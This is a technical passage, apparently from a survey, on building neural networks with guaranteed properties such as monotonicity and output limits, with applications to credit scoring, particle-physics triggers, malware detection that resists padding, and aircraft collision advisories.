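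**Other designs.** *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) lists a method that learns a positive slope h and integrates it, giving f(x) = b + ∫₀ˣ h(t) dt. This method can approximate the flat part of the speed network by making h very small there. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, adapt a type of network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They write the curves' coefficients as exponentials, which makes the network monotone for all parameter values. An earlier version guaranteed monotonicity for only some parameter values.

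The choice of design often has little effect on accuracy. Sartor and colleagues tested nine monotone models on predicting loan defaults, and all scored between 63.7% and 65.4%. The older method of using non-negative weights and sigmoids reached 65.2%. The study included no unconstrained model, so these results do not show how much monotonicity reduces accuracy, if at all.

### Constraining only some inputs

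Most applications need *partial monotonicity*, where the constraint applies to only some inputs. A bank may want the estimated risk of default to rise with debt, but not necessarily with age. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, connect this to EU capital rules, which require banks' internal rating models to produce plausible and intuitive estimates. The European Banking Authority expects an assessment of the economic relationship between each risk factor and the output. Polo-Molina and colleagues interpret this as requiring monotonicity in inputs such as credit history.

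To make a model monotone in only some inputs, a developer using the limited-slope design adds the linear term only for those constrained inputs. In a lattice, the table values need to rise only in the directions of those inputs. With non-negative weights, an ordinary network can process the other inputs first and pass its outputs to the monotone part, along with the constrained inputs. When the other inputs are fixed, those outputs are constant, so the proof for non-negative weights still applies.

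Many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. If every tree is monotone, so is the sum. The training program rejects any split on debt that would give the high-debt side a lower predicted risk. It must also restrict later splits, which could otherwise give a low-debt group a higher predicted risk than a high-debt group. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that the software libraries XGBoost and LightGBM do this by limiting the values at the ends of the branches, while CatBoost adjusts those values after each new tree.

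A decision tree computes a step function, and with enough steps it can approximate any continuous monotone function. The limits placed on later branches to enforce monotonicity exclude some monotone trees, so training may not find the best one.

### What the constraint costs

Koklev trained tree ensembles with and without a monotonicity constraint on five public credit data sets, using the same data splits and search over settings for both. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The table gives the relative loss of AUC caused by the constraint, averaged over the three libraries.

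| Data set | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

The constraint reduced predictive performance very little on the two largest data sets. The German result is uncertain because the test set had only 300 cases. On the Polish data, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by 12.9%. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a data set of this size.

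Some of the 41 constraints may also have been wrong. As a check, Koklev reversed all the constraints and retrained the XGBoost models. The loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit and from 0.1% to 9.7% on Lending Club. On the Polish data it rose by a factor of 1.6, so the constraints chosen from economic reasoning fitted that data only a little better than their opposites.

A constraint may be false even if imposing it barely increases a model's error. Kriuk (2026) shows in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that imposing a constraint increases error by no more than leaving out the constrained inputs would. A model that ignores an input satisfies the constraint, because its output never falls as that input rises. The best constrained model is therefore at least as good as the best model without those inputs. If the remaining inputs carry the same information,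 even a false constraint barely increases error.

Kriuk predicted the severity of wildfires from 26,681 records, with monotonicity constraints on four weather inputs. When the model also received latitude and longitude, the constraints lowered its score by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the coordinates, the same constraints lowered the score by 0.347.

Koklev's reversed constraints reduced performance by 9.7% on Lending Club, so by this bound the constrained inputs must contribute roughly that much or more to the model's performance. The original constraints reduced it by only 0.1%, which is therefore good evidence that they are true, at least for that data. Trained models only approximate the best possible ones, so differences of a fraction of a percent mean little.

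### When the training data point the wrong way

A constraint can be worth having even when it lowers the score on the training task. The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, uses a *trigger*, a program that decides in real time which particle collisions to record and permanently discards the rest. The trigger looks for particles containing a heavy quark. These particles typically fly about a centimetre before they decay.

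In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) found that an unconstrained network learned to reject candidate decays very far from the collision point. Most of these candidates in the simulated training data were false, so rejecting them increased the total number of real decays kept. But physicists particularly wanted the longest-lived particles, including unknown ones that no training set could contain.

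The team then required the score to rise with distance and momentum. In a simplified test with two inputs, monotone trees and a monotone network with limited slope both kept a nearly constant share of decays with lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but lost a few percent of decays overall. The physicists chose the network because its output varies smoothly, while the trees' jagged output can distort later measurements.

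*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that combines pairs of particle tracks and constrains four of its nine inputs. In simulation, it kept more decays of particles that had travelled far than an unconstrained network of the same size, and performed about equally well on the rest. Its efficiency still dropped at the greatest distances, because the unconstrained inputs could make those decays look like background.

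This became a larger problem as the experiment began to record about five collisions at a time instead of one. Tracks from separate collisions can combine into a false decay with an apparently long lifetime. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) report in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* that the networks can then score long lifetimes lower, even though they are monotone in the chosen inputs. Their structure guarantees nothing about lifetime because lifetime is not an input. In one simulated decay, the share of events kept by the two-track network fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond beyond 4 picoseconds. Adding a penalty during training, which is a soft constraint, reduced the decline to about 1.1 points per picosecond.

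A monotonicity constraint concerns pairs of cases that differ in only one input, and real data rarely contain such pairs. Kitouni and colleagues warn against requiring the output to rise with each of two inputs that always move in opposite directions. Because neither input ever changes while the other stays fixed, the data cannot show whether either constraint is true.

A constraint that is true only on average can be dangerous. Property 2 seems reasonable because most long readings mean that the road is clear, but the broken sensor also reports 100 metres. With enough examples of failures, an ordinary network could learn to permit only a low speed at that reading. A monotone network that permits 11 m/s at 40 metres must permit at least 11 m/s at 100 metres, however many failures the training data contain. The engineer could add an unconstrained second input that indicates whether the sensor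 is working. The constraint would then apply only between readings with the same sensor status, and the network could slow the car whenever the sensor fails.

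## Monotonicity against an adversary: malware detection

Unlike the broken distance sensor that misleads the speed network, attackers who write malicious software (malware) mislead detectors on purpose. They can also test many versions of a program before releasing one. A common trick is padding, in which the attacker leaves the harmful code in place and adds harmless-looking content until the detector's score drops below the alarm threshold.

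The trick of adding content to evade a detector goes back to spam, according to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past filters by adding words that are common in legitimate email. Other researchers later inserted content into malicious PDF files and reduced a detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. In 2019, Microsoft described an attack that hid well-known malware by appending text strings from a computer game.

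Robustness to small changes is little help in malware detection. An altered photograph has to look right to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can add as many as they like.

### Why padding cannot lower a monotone score

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the goal as a property. Let M be the set of changes that an attacker can make to a program. Let φ be the function that turns a program into a list of numbers, called features, and let f be the detector's score. The detector raises an alarm if the score is at least τ. It is robust against M if, whenever changes in M turn a program P into P′,

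f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Two conditions are enough to prove this:

1. No change in M lowers any feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
2. The score is monotone in the features, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

Therefore, if P reaches the threshold, so does P′. The proof holds for any number of changes, even if the attacker knows every weight in the model. A developer can guarantee the second condition through the model's structure, but the first is a claim about software and attackers that nobody can confirm by examining the model.

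Gimenez and colleagues also show that, conversely, every robust detector is a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. We can see this by replacing all the features with a single number w, which is 1 if the robust detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. Robustness means that no change in M can turn w from 1 to 0, so w meets the first condition. A detector that outputs w is monotone in w, so it meets the second condition.

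The published proof uses the score where this version uses the alarm. That requires a stronger assumption, because a robust detector's score may fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and still be above an alarm threshold of 0.5. In either version, the converse shows that monotone models are general enough in principle, but it doesn't give a developer a way to find the right features, because computing w already requires a robust detector.

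### Choosing features that an attacker can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues were the first to use monotonicity in this way, in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They started from the yes-or-no features of an existing detector for Windows programs and asked how easily an attacker could change each one. A feature was usable if it was hard to change, or easy to change in only one direction. They kept 8 of the 13 feature categories and recoded some features so that the easy direction always raised the value.

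| Information about the program | What an attacker can easily do | Monotone feature |
|---|---|---|
| Imported library functions | Import more without using them | 1 if the program imports the function |
| Digital signature | Remove it | 1 if a given trusted company has not signed the program |
| Number of files opened | Open more files | One feature per power of two: 1 if the program opens at least that many |
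| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Start using one, or switch to another | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Internet addresses contacted | Change them freely | None; the team dropped these |

The team also had to correct the import features. A program can list a library function in its file or load it while running, and an attacker can easily switch between the two. With separate features, switching would lower one and raise the other, so the team merged them.

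Incer and colleagues trained tree ensembles on a collection of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. For the main comparison, they tested on programs that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had scanned after the training period. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary detector found 74.6% of the malware and the monotone one found 61.9%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It reflects both the monotonicity requirement and the removal of features that the ordinary detector still used.

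Most of the loss disappears if the system raises an alarm whenever either detector does. One such combination found 73% of the malware, still with about 1% false positives. The monotone detector alone found 56%, and the permitted changes cannot hide any of those programs, but an attacker could still hide the other 17%.

Microsoft's antivirus product also combines monotone and ordinary models, but a further classifier produces the verdict from their results. The company deployed its first monotone models in late 2018 and had three when it described them in 2019. The monotone models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both. One of the three protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. Microsoft's product documentation still listed monotone models in 2025.

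The two teams made different assumptions about signatures. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a trusted company to sign their malware, so they let a signature lower the score, but only if it came from a well-known company that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and that the LockerGoga ransomware carried a valid signature. Microsoft's monotone models therefore do not treat a signature as evidence that a program is harmless.

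### Scoring a program while it runs

A detector can also examine what a program does. Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, built monotone models at the antivirus company Kaspersky that score a log of a program's actions. A new line in the log can raise the score but never lower it. This protects against padding with harmless actions, and the detector never withdraws an alarm as the program continues.

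The team used 2.9 million logs for training and 1.2 million for testing. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On complete logs, the ordinary model reached 0.999998 and the best monotone model 0.993811. In a million such pairs, the ordinary model would misrank about 2 and the monotone model about 6,200.

The ranking reversed when the models had to classify programs as they ran. A real-time system stops a program as soon as its score is too high, so the verdict depends on the highest score at any point in the log. By that measure, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.511 on a sample of 1,000 logs, barely better than chance. It relied heavily on harmless actions to lower the score, so a harmless program could look malicious before performing them. The monotone models kept the same AUC because their highest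 score is always the final one.

In one example, a ransomware program encrypted files one after another, and the monotone model's score crossed the threshold after about 350 logged events. Stopping the program at that point would have saved the remaining files.

### MalSets

All of these detectors use features that the developers fix before deployment, which is a weakness because later software can contain features they don't cover. A standard tool for Android describes each app as a set of text strings, such as permissions, system functions and web addresses. In the data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year.

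Many Android detectors have one yes-or-no input for each of about 10,000 chosen strings. DeepDrebin, a neural network from 2017, is typical. Each string has a list of 200 weights, and its first layer adds the lists for all the strings present in the app. The 200 totals, called channels, then pass through ReLUs.

When contributions from different strings are added together, harmless strings can cancel malicious ones. Suppose the permission to send text messages adds 3 to a channel and each harmless string subtracts 1. Three harmless strings bring the total to 0, so the evidence is lost before the output layer. Requiring non-negative weights only in the output layer cannot restore that evidence.

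MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, works in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers. It accepts any string, including those that never occurred in training.
2. A small network turns each list into 200 channel values. Its weights can have any sign.
3. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the largest value among all the app's strings.
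4. The score is a weighted sum of the 200 channels, with non-negative weights.

The network in step 2 processes each string separately, so adding strings doesn't change the values for the existing ones. Adding values to a set can't lower its maximum, so no channel's value can fall. In the example above, the largest of 3, −1, −1 and −1 is still 3. The channels therefore meet the first condition of the proof, and the non-negative weights in step 4 meet the second.

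Without the constraint in step 4, an attacker can add strings that raise a channel with a negative weight. The malicious evidence is still there, but the harmless evidence outweighs it.

To test this, Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, when about one app in ten was malicious. Each month, they updated every detector using the correct labels for 400 apps, mostly those for which its predictions were least certain.

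The simulated attackers had 33,280 fragments of code from harmless apps and could add up to 100 to each malicious app. One attacker chose fragments at random, and another chose at random from only those that would change the detector's input. Two more sent trial versions to the detector and used its responses to choose fragments. The strongest, a *white-box* attacker, knew the whole model and always added the fragment that lowered the detector's score most. The team calculated how the fragments would change each app's set of strings, using effects that earlier researchers had recorded.

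The table gives F1 without an attack and the share of detected malware that the white-box attacker could hide. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. For example, a detector that finds 40% of the malware and is correct in 40% of its alarms has an F1 of 40.

| Detector | Weights that must be non-negative | F1 | Hidden by the white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
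| DeepDrebin | None | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | Output layer | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | All | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets design | None | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | Output layer | 38.4 | 0% |

The other four attackers also never evaded MalSets. The proof already rules out evasion, so these results mainly confirm that the software implements the design correctly. Defences without such a proof did worse. SEC-SVM, a linear detector designed to resist attacks, no longer detected any of the malware after the white-box attacker modified it.

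DeepDrebin's F1 with only non-negative weights may be low partly because small contributions add up, so a large harmless app can reach a high score. MalSets avoids this by taking the maximum. However, when Herzog and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum, F1 fell only to 36.3. That version was still monotone because its channel values are never negative. The training method probably explains part of the difference too. On the months used for tuning, MalSets' F1 fell from 76.9 to 65.8 when the team trained it with DeepDrebin's settings.

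### The price of ignoring harmless evidence

The constraint lowers MalSets's F1 by about a fifth. In Koklev's credit data, monotonicity reduced AUC by at most 2.4%. The measures differ, but there is also reason to expect a larger loss in malware detection. A bank chooses constraints it believes are true of its customers, whereas the malware constraint is false for ordinary data, because some strings are real evidence that an app is harmless. The detector's developers give up this evidence because attackers can fake it.

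Some of the accuracy lost to monotonicity is unavoidable for a given set of features. If a harmless app contains every string that a malicious app contains, any monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem shrinks as the detector uses more strings, affecting 32% of the malware with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with all strings.

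Whether the monotonicity constraint is worth the lower F1 without attacks depends on how often attackers pad their malware and how quickly defenders learn from it. With no attacks, the unconstrained version of MalSets had an F1 of 48.1, against 38.4 for MalSets. Under the white-box attack, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 2.3 without training on padded apps, and recovered to 36.7 when the monthly updates included them. It recovered only to 30.3 when attackers kept padding each app until the detector missed it and was confident enough not to select it for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in every case.

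### Deleting and moving content

The guarantee for MalSets covers only additions. An attacker who removes a suspicious string, or disguises it so that the analysis tool no longer extracts it, can lower a channel. Herzog and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, compared insertion and deletion as ways to evade detection. A PDF file is a tree of objects, and their detectors had 3,514 yes-or-no features recording which paths through the tree exist. The table shows the share of malicious test files for which they could prove that no change of a given kind would prevent detection.

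| Permitted change | Ordinary network | 100 monotone trees |
|---|---|---|
| Insert anything anywhere | 0% | 99.0% |
| Delete any part of one main branch | 90.3% | 7.7% |
| Delete any parts of two main branches | 49.8% | 0% |

The monotone detector was far more vulnerable to deletion than the ordinary network. It treats only the presence of content as evidence, so removing content can only lower the score. It also had more false positives, at 1.78% of harmless files compared with 0.07%. Chen and colleagues trained another network to withstand both insertion and deletion. Its false-positive rate was similar, at 1.89%, and proofs of its robustness covered 89% of files for unlimited insertion and 99% for deletion from one branch.

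One search evaded every monotone detector by changing at most 15 features per file, but it deleted the harmful code, so none of the resulting PDFs was still malicious. The team then wrote an attack that moved this code to another place in the PDF's tree where the reader would still run it. Monotonicity gives no protection against such a move, because it combines a deletion with an insertion. Together with other deletions, the move defeated the 100-tree detector on every file, using at most ten feature changes per file and sometimes only one.

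### Features that padding can lower

An attacker who only adds content to a file can still break the guarantee if the addition lowers a feature's value, which usually happens when the feature records a proportion. Suppose 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, or 10%, have a suspicious value. If the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the proportion falls to 5%. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes histograms that record proportions.

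Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features chosen because attackers cannot easily lower them, such as the number of sections in a file. They ran eight automated attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious programs that the detector recognised. "Resisted" is the share of these programs that no attack could hide.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER |
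|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone models resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary ones, so monotonicity gave no benefit once the first condition failed. With the 40 features, the ordinary network resisted every attack too, and its AUC was 21 points higher than the monotone network's. But its 100% resistance was measured on only eight attacks, each run within a time limit. The proof for the monotone models also covers untried attacks, as long as they cannot lower any of the 40 features.

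Substitution causes a similar problem. Windows programs can create a file with either of two nearly equivalent functions, so an attacker can replace one with the other. This lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so it is a safe feature, unlike the separate counts. Incer and colleagues did much the same by hand when they merged the two kinds of import.

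Gimenez and colleagues automated this step in a system called ERDALT. It records the vector δ of changes in the features for each example attack it learns from. A linear layer L combines the original features into new ones, and training pushes L(δ) to be non-negative for every recorded δ. A monotone network then scores the new features. If an attacker applies several changes in a row, their vectors add up. Because L is linear, its output changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …, which is non-negative if each term is.

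With 1,033 attack examples, ERDALT resisted 96.0% of attacks on EMBER features and reached an AUC of 93.0%. The proof requires that an attacker can produce only finitely many δ and that the training examples include all of them. Histograms don't meet this requirement, because the effect of padding on a proportion depends on the size of the file.

### Malware that the detector misses

The property covers only programs that already trigger an alarm, so it does not help detect a malicious program that scores below the threshold. Evasion rates also leave such programs out, because they count only malware that the detector found before the attack. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the property, just as the constant output 0 satisfies both properties of the speed network.

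Chen and colleagues tested such a case by inserting malicious code into a harmless PDF. The 100-tree monotone detector found 48.8% of the resulting files. Its guarantee covers such a file only if the inserted code's features alone reach the threshold, and other parts of the original malware may have contributed to its score.

New malware can also have few of the features that a detector learned from older examples. Incer and colleagues trained monotone detectors on data up to November 2013. One of them found 62% of the malware in the scans that immediately followed, but by June 2014, without retraining, it found 36%.

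Regular retraining helps, but Herzog and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit it by adding malicious strings to harmless apps that later become training data. The retrained detector would still be monotone but could give those strings almost no weight.

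## Limiting outputs, inside the model and around it

Monotonicity governs how a model's outputs compare with one another, while Property 1 limits the output itself. Within ten metres of an obstacle, the speed network may permit at most 5 m/s. The simplest way to guarantee such a limit is *clipping*, a final step that replaces any higher speed in that region with 5 m/s.

Clipping can cause a jump at the region's edge. Suppose the model has learned the rule v = d, which allows speeds that are too high. After clipping, it permits 5 m/s at 10 metres but 10.1 m/s at 10.1 metres, so a sensor error of 10 centimetres can double the permitted speed. A car driving at the permitted speed would also have to slow by about 5 m/s within those 10 centimetres, which takes a deceleration of about 39 times gravity. The car would therefore enter the region too fast, even though the model satisfies Property 1.

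### Blending sub-models

Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, avoid the jump by blending several sub-models. For a single limit, they blend a free sub-model, which may output anything, with a constrained one, whose output always stays within the limit. The blend uses only the constrained sub-model inside the region and gradually shifts weight to the free one outside it.

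A *proximity function* ς sets the weight on the free sub-model. It is 0 everywhere in the region and approaches 1 far away from it:

ς(x) = 1 − exp(−(D(x)/σ₁)^σ₂)

D(x) is the distance from the input x to the region, σ₁ sets the distance scale, and σ₂ sets the shape of the curve. Engineers can choose σ₁ and σ₂ or let training adjust them.

For Property 1, the region is d ≤ 10. Let the free sub-model be v = d, let the constrained one output 4 m/s, and set σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 2. At 12 metres the calculation is:

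1. The distance to the region is 12 − 10 = 2.
2. The exponent is (2/5)² = 0.16.
3. The weight on the free sub-model is 1 − exp(−0.16) = 0.148.
4. The output is 0.148 × 12 + 0.852 × 4 = 5.18 m/s.

This is slightly above 5 m/s, which is allowed because Property 1 does not cover 12 metres. The table compares blending and clipping, with the constrained sub-model at 4 m/s throughout.

| d (m) | Free (m/s) | Weight on free | Blended (m/s) | Clipped (m/s) |
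|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.0004 | 4.00 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.148 | 5.18 | 12 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.632 | 10.95 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.982 | 19.71 | 20 |

The jump is gone, but the limit now affects distances it was not meant to cover. At 15 metres, it still lowers the free prediction by 4 m/s. A smaller σ₁ would reduce this effect but make the rise steeper. The rise is already too steep for a real car, which would have to brake at about 15 m/s² to follow the blended speeds from 15 metres down to 12.

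With several limits, the construction needs more sub-models. Suppose there are c constraints, each requiring that F(x) lie in the output set Bᵢ whenever x lies in the input region Aᵢ. Each sub-model G_b has a label b of c bits. If bit i is 1, the sub-model always outputs a value in Bᵢ. The weights and the blended output, which Mell and colleagues call a *safe predictor*, are

w_b(x) = (product of ςᵢ(x) over all i with bᵢ = 0) × (product of 1 − ςᵢ(x) over all i with bᵢ = 1)

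F(x) = Σ w_b(x) G_b(x) / Σ w_b(x)

Their theorem is that F(x) lies in Bᵢ whenever x lies in Aᵢ. The proof has four steps:

1. If x lies in Aᵢ, then ςᵢ(x) = 0.
2. Every sub-model with bᵢ = 0 has ςᵢ(x) as a factor in its weight, so its weight is zero.
3. All remaining sub-models have bᵢ = 1, so their outputs lie in Bᵢ.
4. F(x) is a weighted average of those outputs. If Bᵢ is convex, the average lies in Bᵢ too.

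A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The speeds allowed by "at most 5 m/s" form a convex set, but the steering angles that avoid an obstacle straight ahead may not. If the vehicle must steer at least 10 degrees to the left or at least 10 degrees to the right, the average of 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right is straight ahead, which is outside the allowed set.

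The proof does not depend on the trained weights, so the guarantee holds before training starts and after every update. The guarantee does require each sub-model to stay within its own output set. For example, to keep a sub-model's output at or below 5, a developer can take an ordinary network g and output 5 − |g|.

With c constraints, the number of sub-models can reach 2^c, which is 1,024 for ten constraints and over a million for twenty. But combinations of regions that never occur need no sub-model. If a second rule limited the speed to 1 m/s within two metres, its region would lie inside the first rule's, so three sub-models would be enough instead of four.

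Blending can break Property 2 even if both sub-models are monotone. Suppose that the constrained one always outputs 4 and the free one always outputs 3. The blended speed then falls from 4 m/s at ten metres to 3.85 m/s at twelve. This cannot happen if the free sub-model G₀ is never lower than the constrained one, G₁. Take two distances d ≤ d′ with weights ς ≤ ς′. Then

(1 − ς)G₁(d) + ςG₀(d) ≤ (1 − ς)G₁(d′) + ςG₀(d′) ≤ (1 − ς′)G₁(d′) + ς′G₀(d′)

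The first inequality holds because both sub-models are monotone. The second holds because weight shifts from G₁ to G₀, whose output is at least as high. A developer can meet this condition by building G₀ as G₁ plus a monotone network whose output is never negative. Clipping a monotone model needs no such condition here, because the model and the limit are both monotone and so is their minimum. Sill's networks also take minimums of monotone functions.

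### Advisories that leave a way out

Mell and colleagues tested their method on VerticalCAS, a simplified model of the ACAS X version for crewed aircraft. VerticalCAS scores nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and issues the one with the highest score. An advisory is *unsafeable* in a given situation if following it could lead to a state where no later advisory would prevent a near collision. Julian and colleagues had found in 2019 that trained networks issued unsafeable advisories in thousands of situations.

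The property requires that an unsafeable advisory not have the highest score. The set of outputs that satisfy it isn't convex. For example, if three advisories score 2, 3 and 0 in one sub-model and 2, 0 and 3 in another, the first advisory has the highest score in neither, but the averages are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so it has the highest score in the blend. Mell and colleagues therefore required an unsafeable advisory to have the lowest score, a stricter rule whose output set is convex.

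Nine advisories could produce up to 512 combinations of regions, but only 30 sub-models were needed. The sub-models shared their first four layers, and each had two layers of its own. The table gives the results for two previous advisories. "Accuracy" is the share of cases in which the network picked the same advisory as the original table of scores.

| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Unsafeable advisories |
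|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0% |

The constraint reduced accuracy slightly or not at all, but the safe predictor had 2,880 neurons and the ordinary network only 270. The extra neurons may have made up for accuracy lost to the constraint. The zeros also depend on other researchers' code, which calculates where each advisory is unsafeable. In some situations every advisory is unsafeable, so no limit on the output can help.

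### Projection layers

Instead of blending, a model can move each forbidden output to a nearby allowed one. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add such a step, called a projection, as the last layer of a network. For an output y with several components and a single constraint a·y ≤ b, the projection is

P(y) = y − (a/‖a‖²) ReLU(a·y − b)

If y satisfies the constraint, the ReLU is zero and y stays the same. Otherwise, the formula moves y to the nearest point on the edge of the allowed set. For example, if the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, the raw output (3, 5) becomes (4, 4). Both a and b may depend on the model's input. With one output and a = 1, the formula simply clips y at an upper limit of b.

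For several constraints, HardNet collects them in the form bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ, where each row of the matrix A gives one quantity to keep between a lower and an upper limit:

P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, each quantity that was outside its limits moves exactly to the nearer limit, and the others keep their values. The result satisfies every constraint but isn't always the closest allowed output.

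The formula requires that, for every input, some output satisfies all the constraints. It also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than the output has dimensions.

Min and Azizan also prove that, on a closed and bounded input domain, if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class, projected networks can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. For example, if the correct speed is at most 5 and the network outputs 7, clipping the output to 5 brings it closer to the correct speed. Enforcing the limit therefore doesn't make the approximation worse. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) makes the same argument for projection to the nearest point of a convex set, which never moves two points farther apart.

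In one test, networks learned a curve between −2 and 2 from 50 points, all between −1.2 and 1.2. The output limits changed from one stretch of the curve to the next. HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty for violations. The limits probably helped most on the outer stretches, where there were no data.

A second test used optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. HardNet satisfied all of them and reached an average objective of −14.10, where lower is better. A conventional solver reached −14.28 but took about 180 times as long. The ordinary network reached −27.43 by violating the constraints.

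The third test was to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles while keeping a cost function low. HardNet satisfied the safety constraints with a cost of 519, while a network with a penalty had a cost of 480 but violated them. A conventional filter, which changes an existing controller's commands as little as safety requires, had a cost of 948. This result favours training with the limit in place over adding it afterwards. But the controller being filtered took no account of the obstacles and had not been trained on the task, which may explain part of the gap.

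HardNet alone does not remove the jump at ten metres. Property 1 sets an upper limit of 5 m/s up to ten metres and no limit beyond, so the projection is the same as clipping. An engineer can remove the jump by making the limit rise gradually beyond ten metres, for example v ≤ 5 + 0.5(d − 10). The rule v = d would then be cut to 6 m/s at twelve metres, and the output would stay monotone. For a single numerical limit, this has the same effect as blending and is much simpler.

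**Dependent constraints.** *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that HardNet's projection can miss the allowed set when the rows of A are not independent. For example, two outputs might each have to be at most 1 and also add up to at most 1. With a generalised form of A⁺, the projection maps the raw output (2, 2) to about (0.67, 0.67), whose sum is 1.33. CAffNet instead treats small groups of constraints as equations and projects the output onto the solutions of each group. It discards candidates that violate any constraint and keeps the remaining one closest to the raw output, here (0.5, 0.5). This works for any number of constraints, but m constraints can require trying up to 2^m − 1 groups.

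**Lost training signal.** Clipping turns raw outputs of 12 and 20 into the same 5, so a small change in the weights makes no difference to the result, and training cannot tell which way to adjust them. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this by pulling every raw output u towards a fixed point u₀ inside the allowed set:

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²)(q(u) − u₀)

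Here q(u) is u if u is allowed, and otherwise the point where the line from u₀ to u leaves the allowed set. The factor r rises with distance and approaches 1 without reaching it. For speeds from 0 to 5, with u₀ = 2.5 and r(t) = (1 + t)/(2 + t), a raw 12 becomes 4.97 and a raw 20 becomes 4.99. These outputs differ, so training still has a slope to follow. However, the output can never be exactly 5, the speed the network should permit between five and ten metres.

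*Pinet* (2025) finds the nearest allowed output for a wider range of convex sets by splitting each into two sets that are easier to project onto. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) applies HardNet to observers, which estimate the internal state of a control system from its measurements.

### Guards that check every output

All these layers require access to the model and a limit that a developer can write as a convex set. Salay and Czarnecki suggest wrapping the model in other components when assuring the model itself is impossible or too expensive. Their designs differ in how much they leave to the model.

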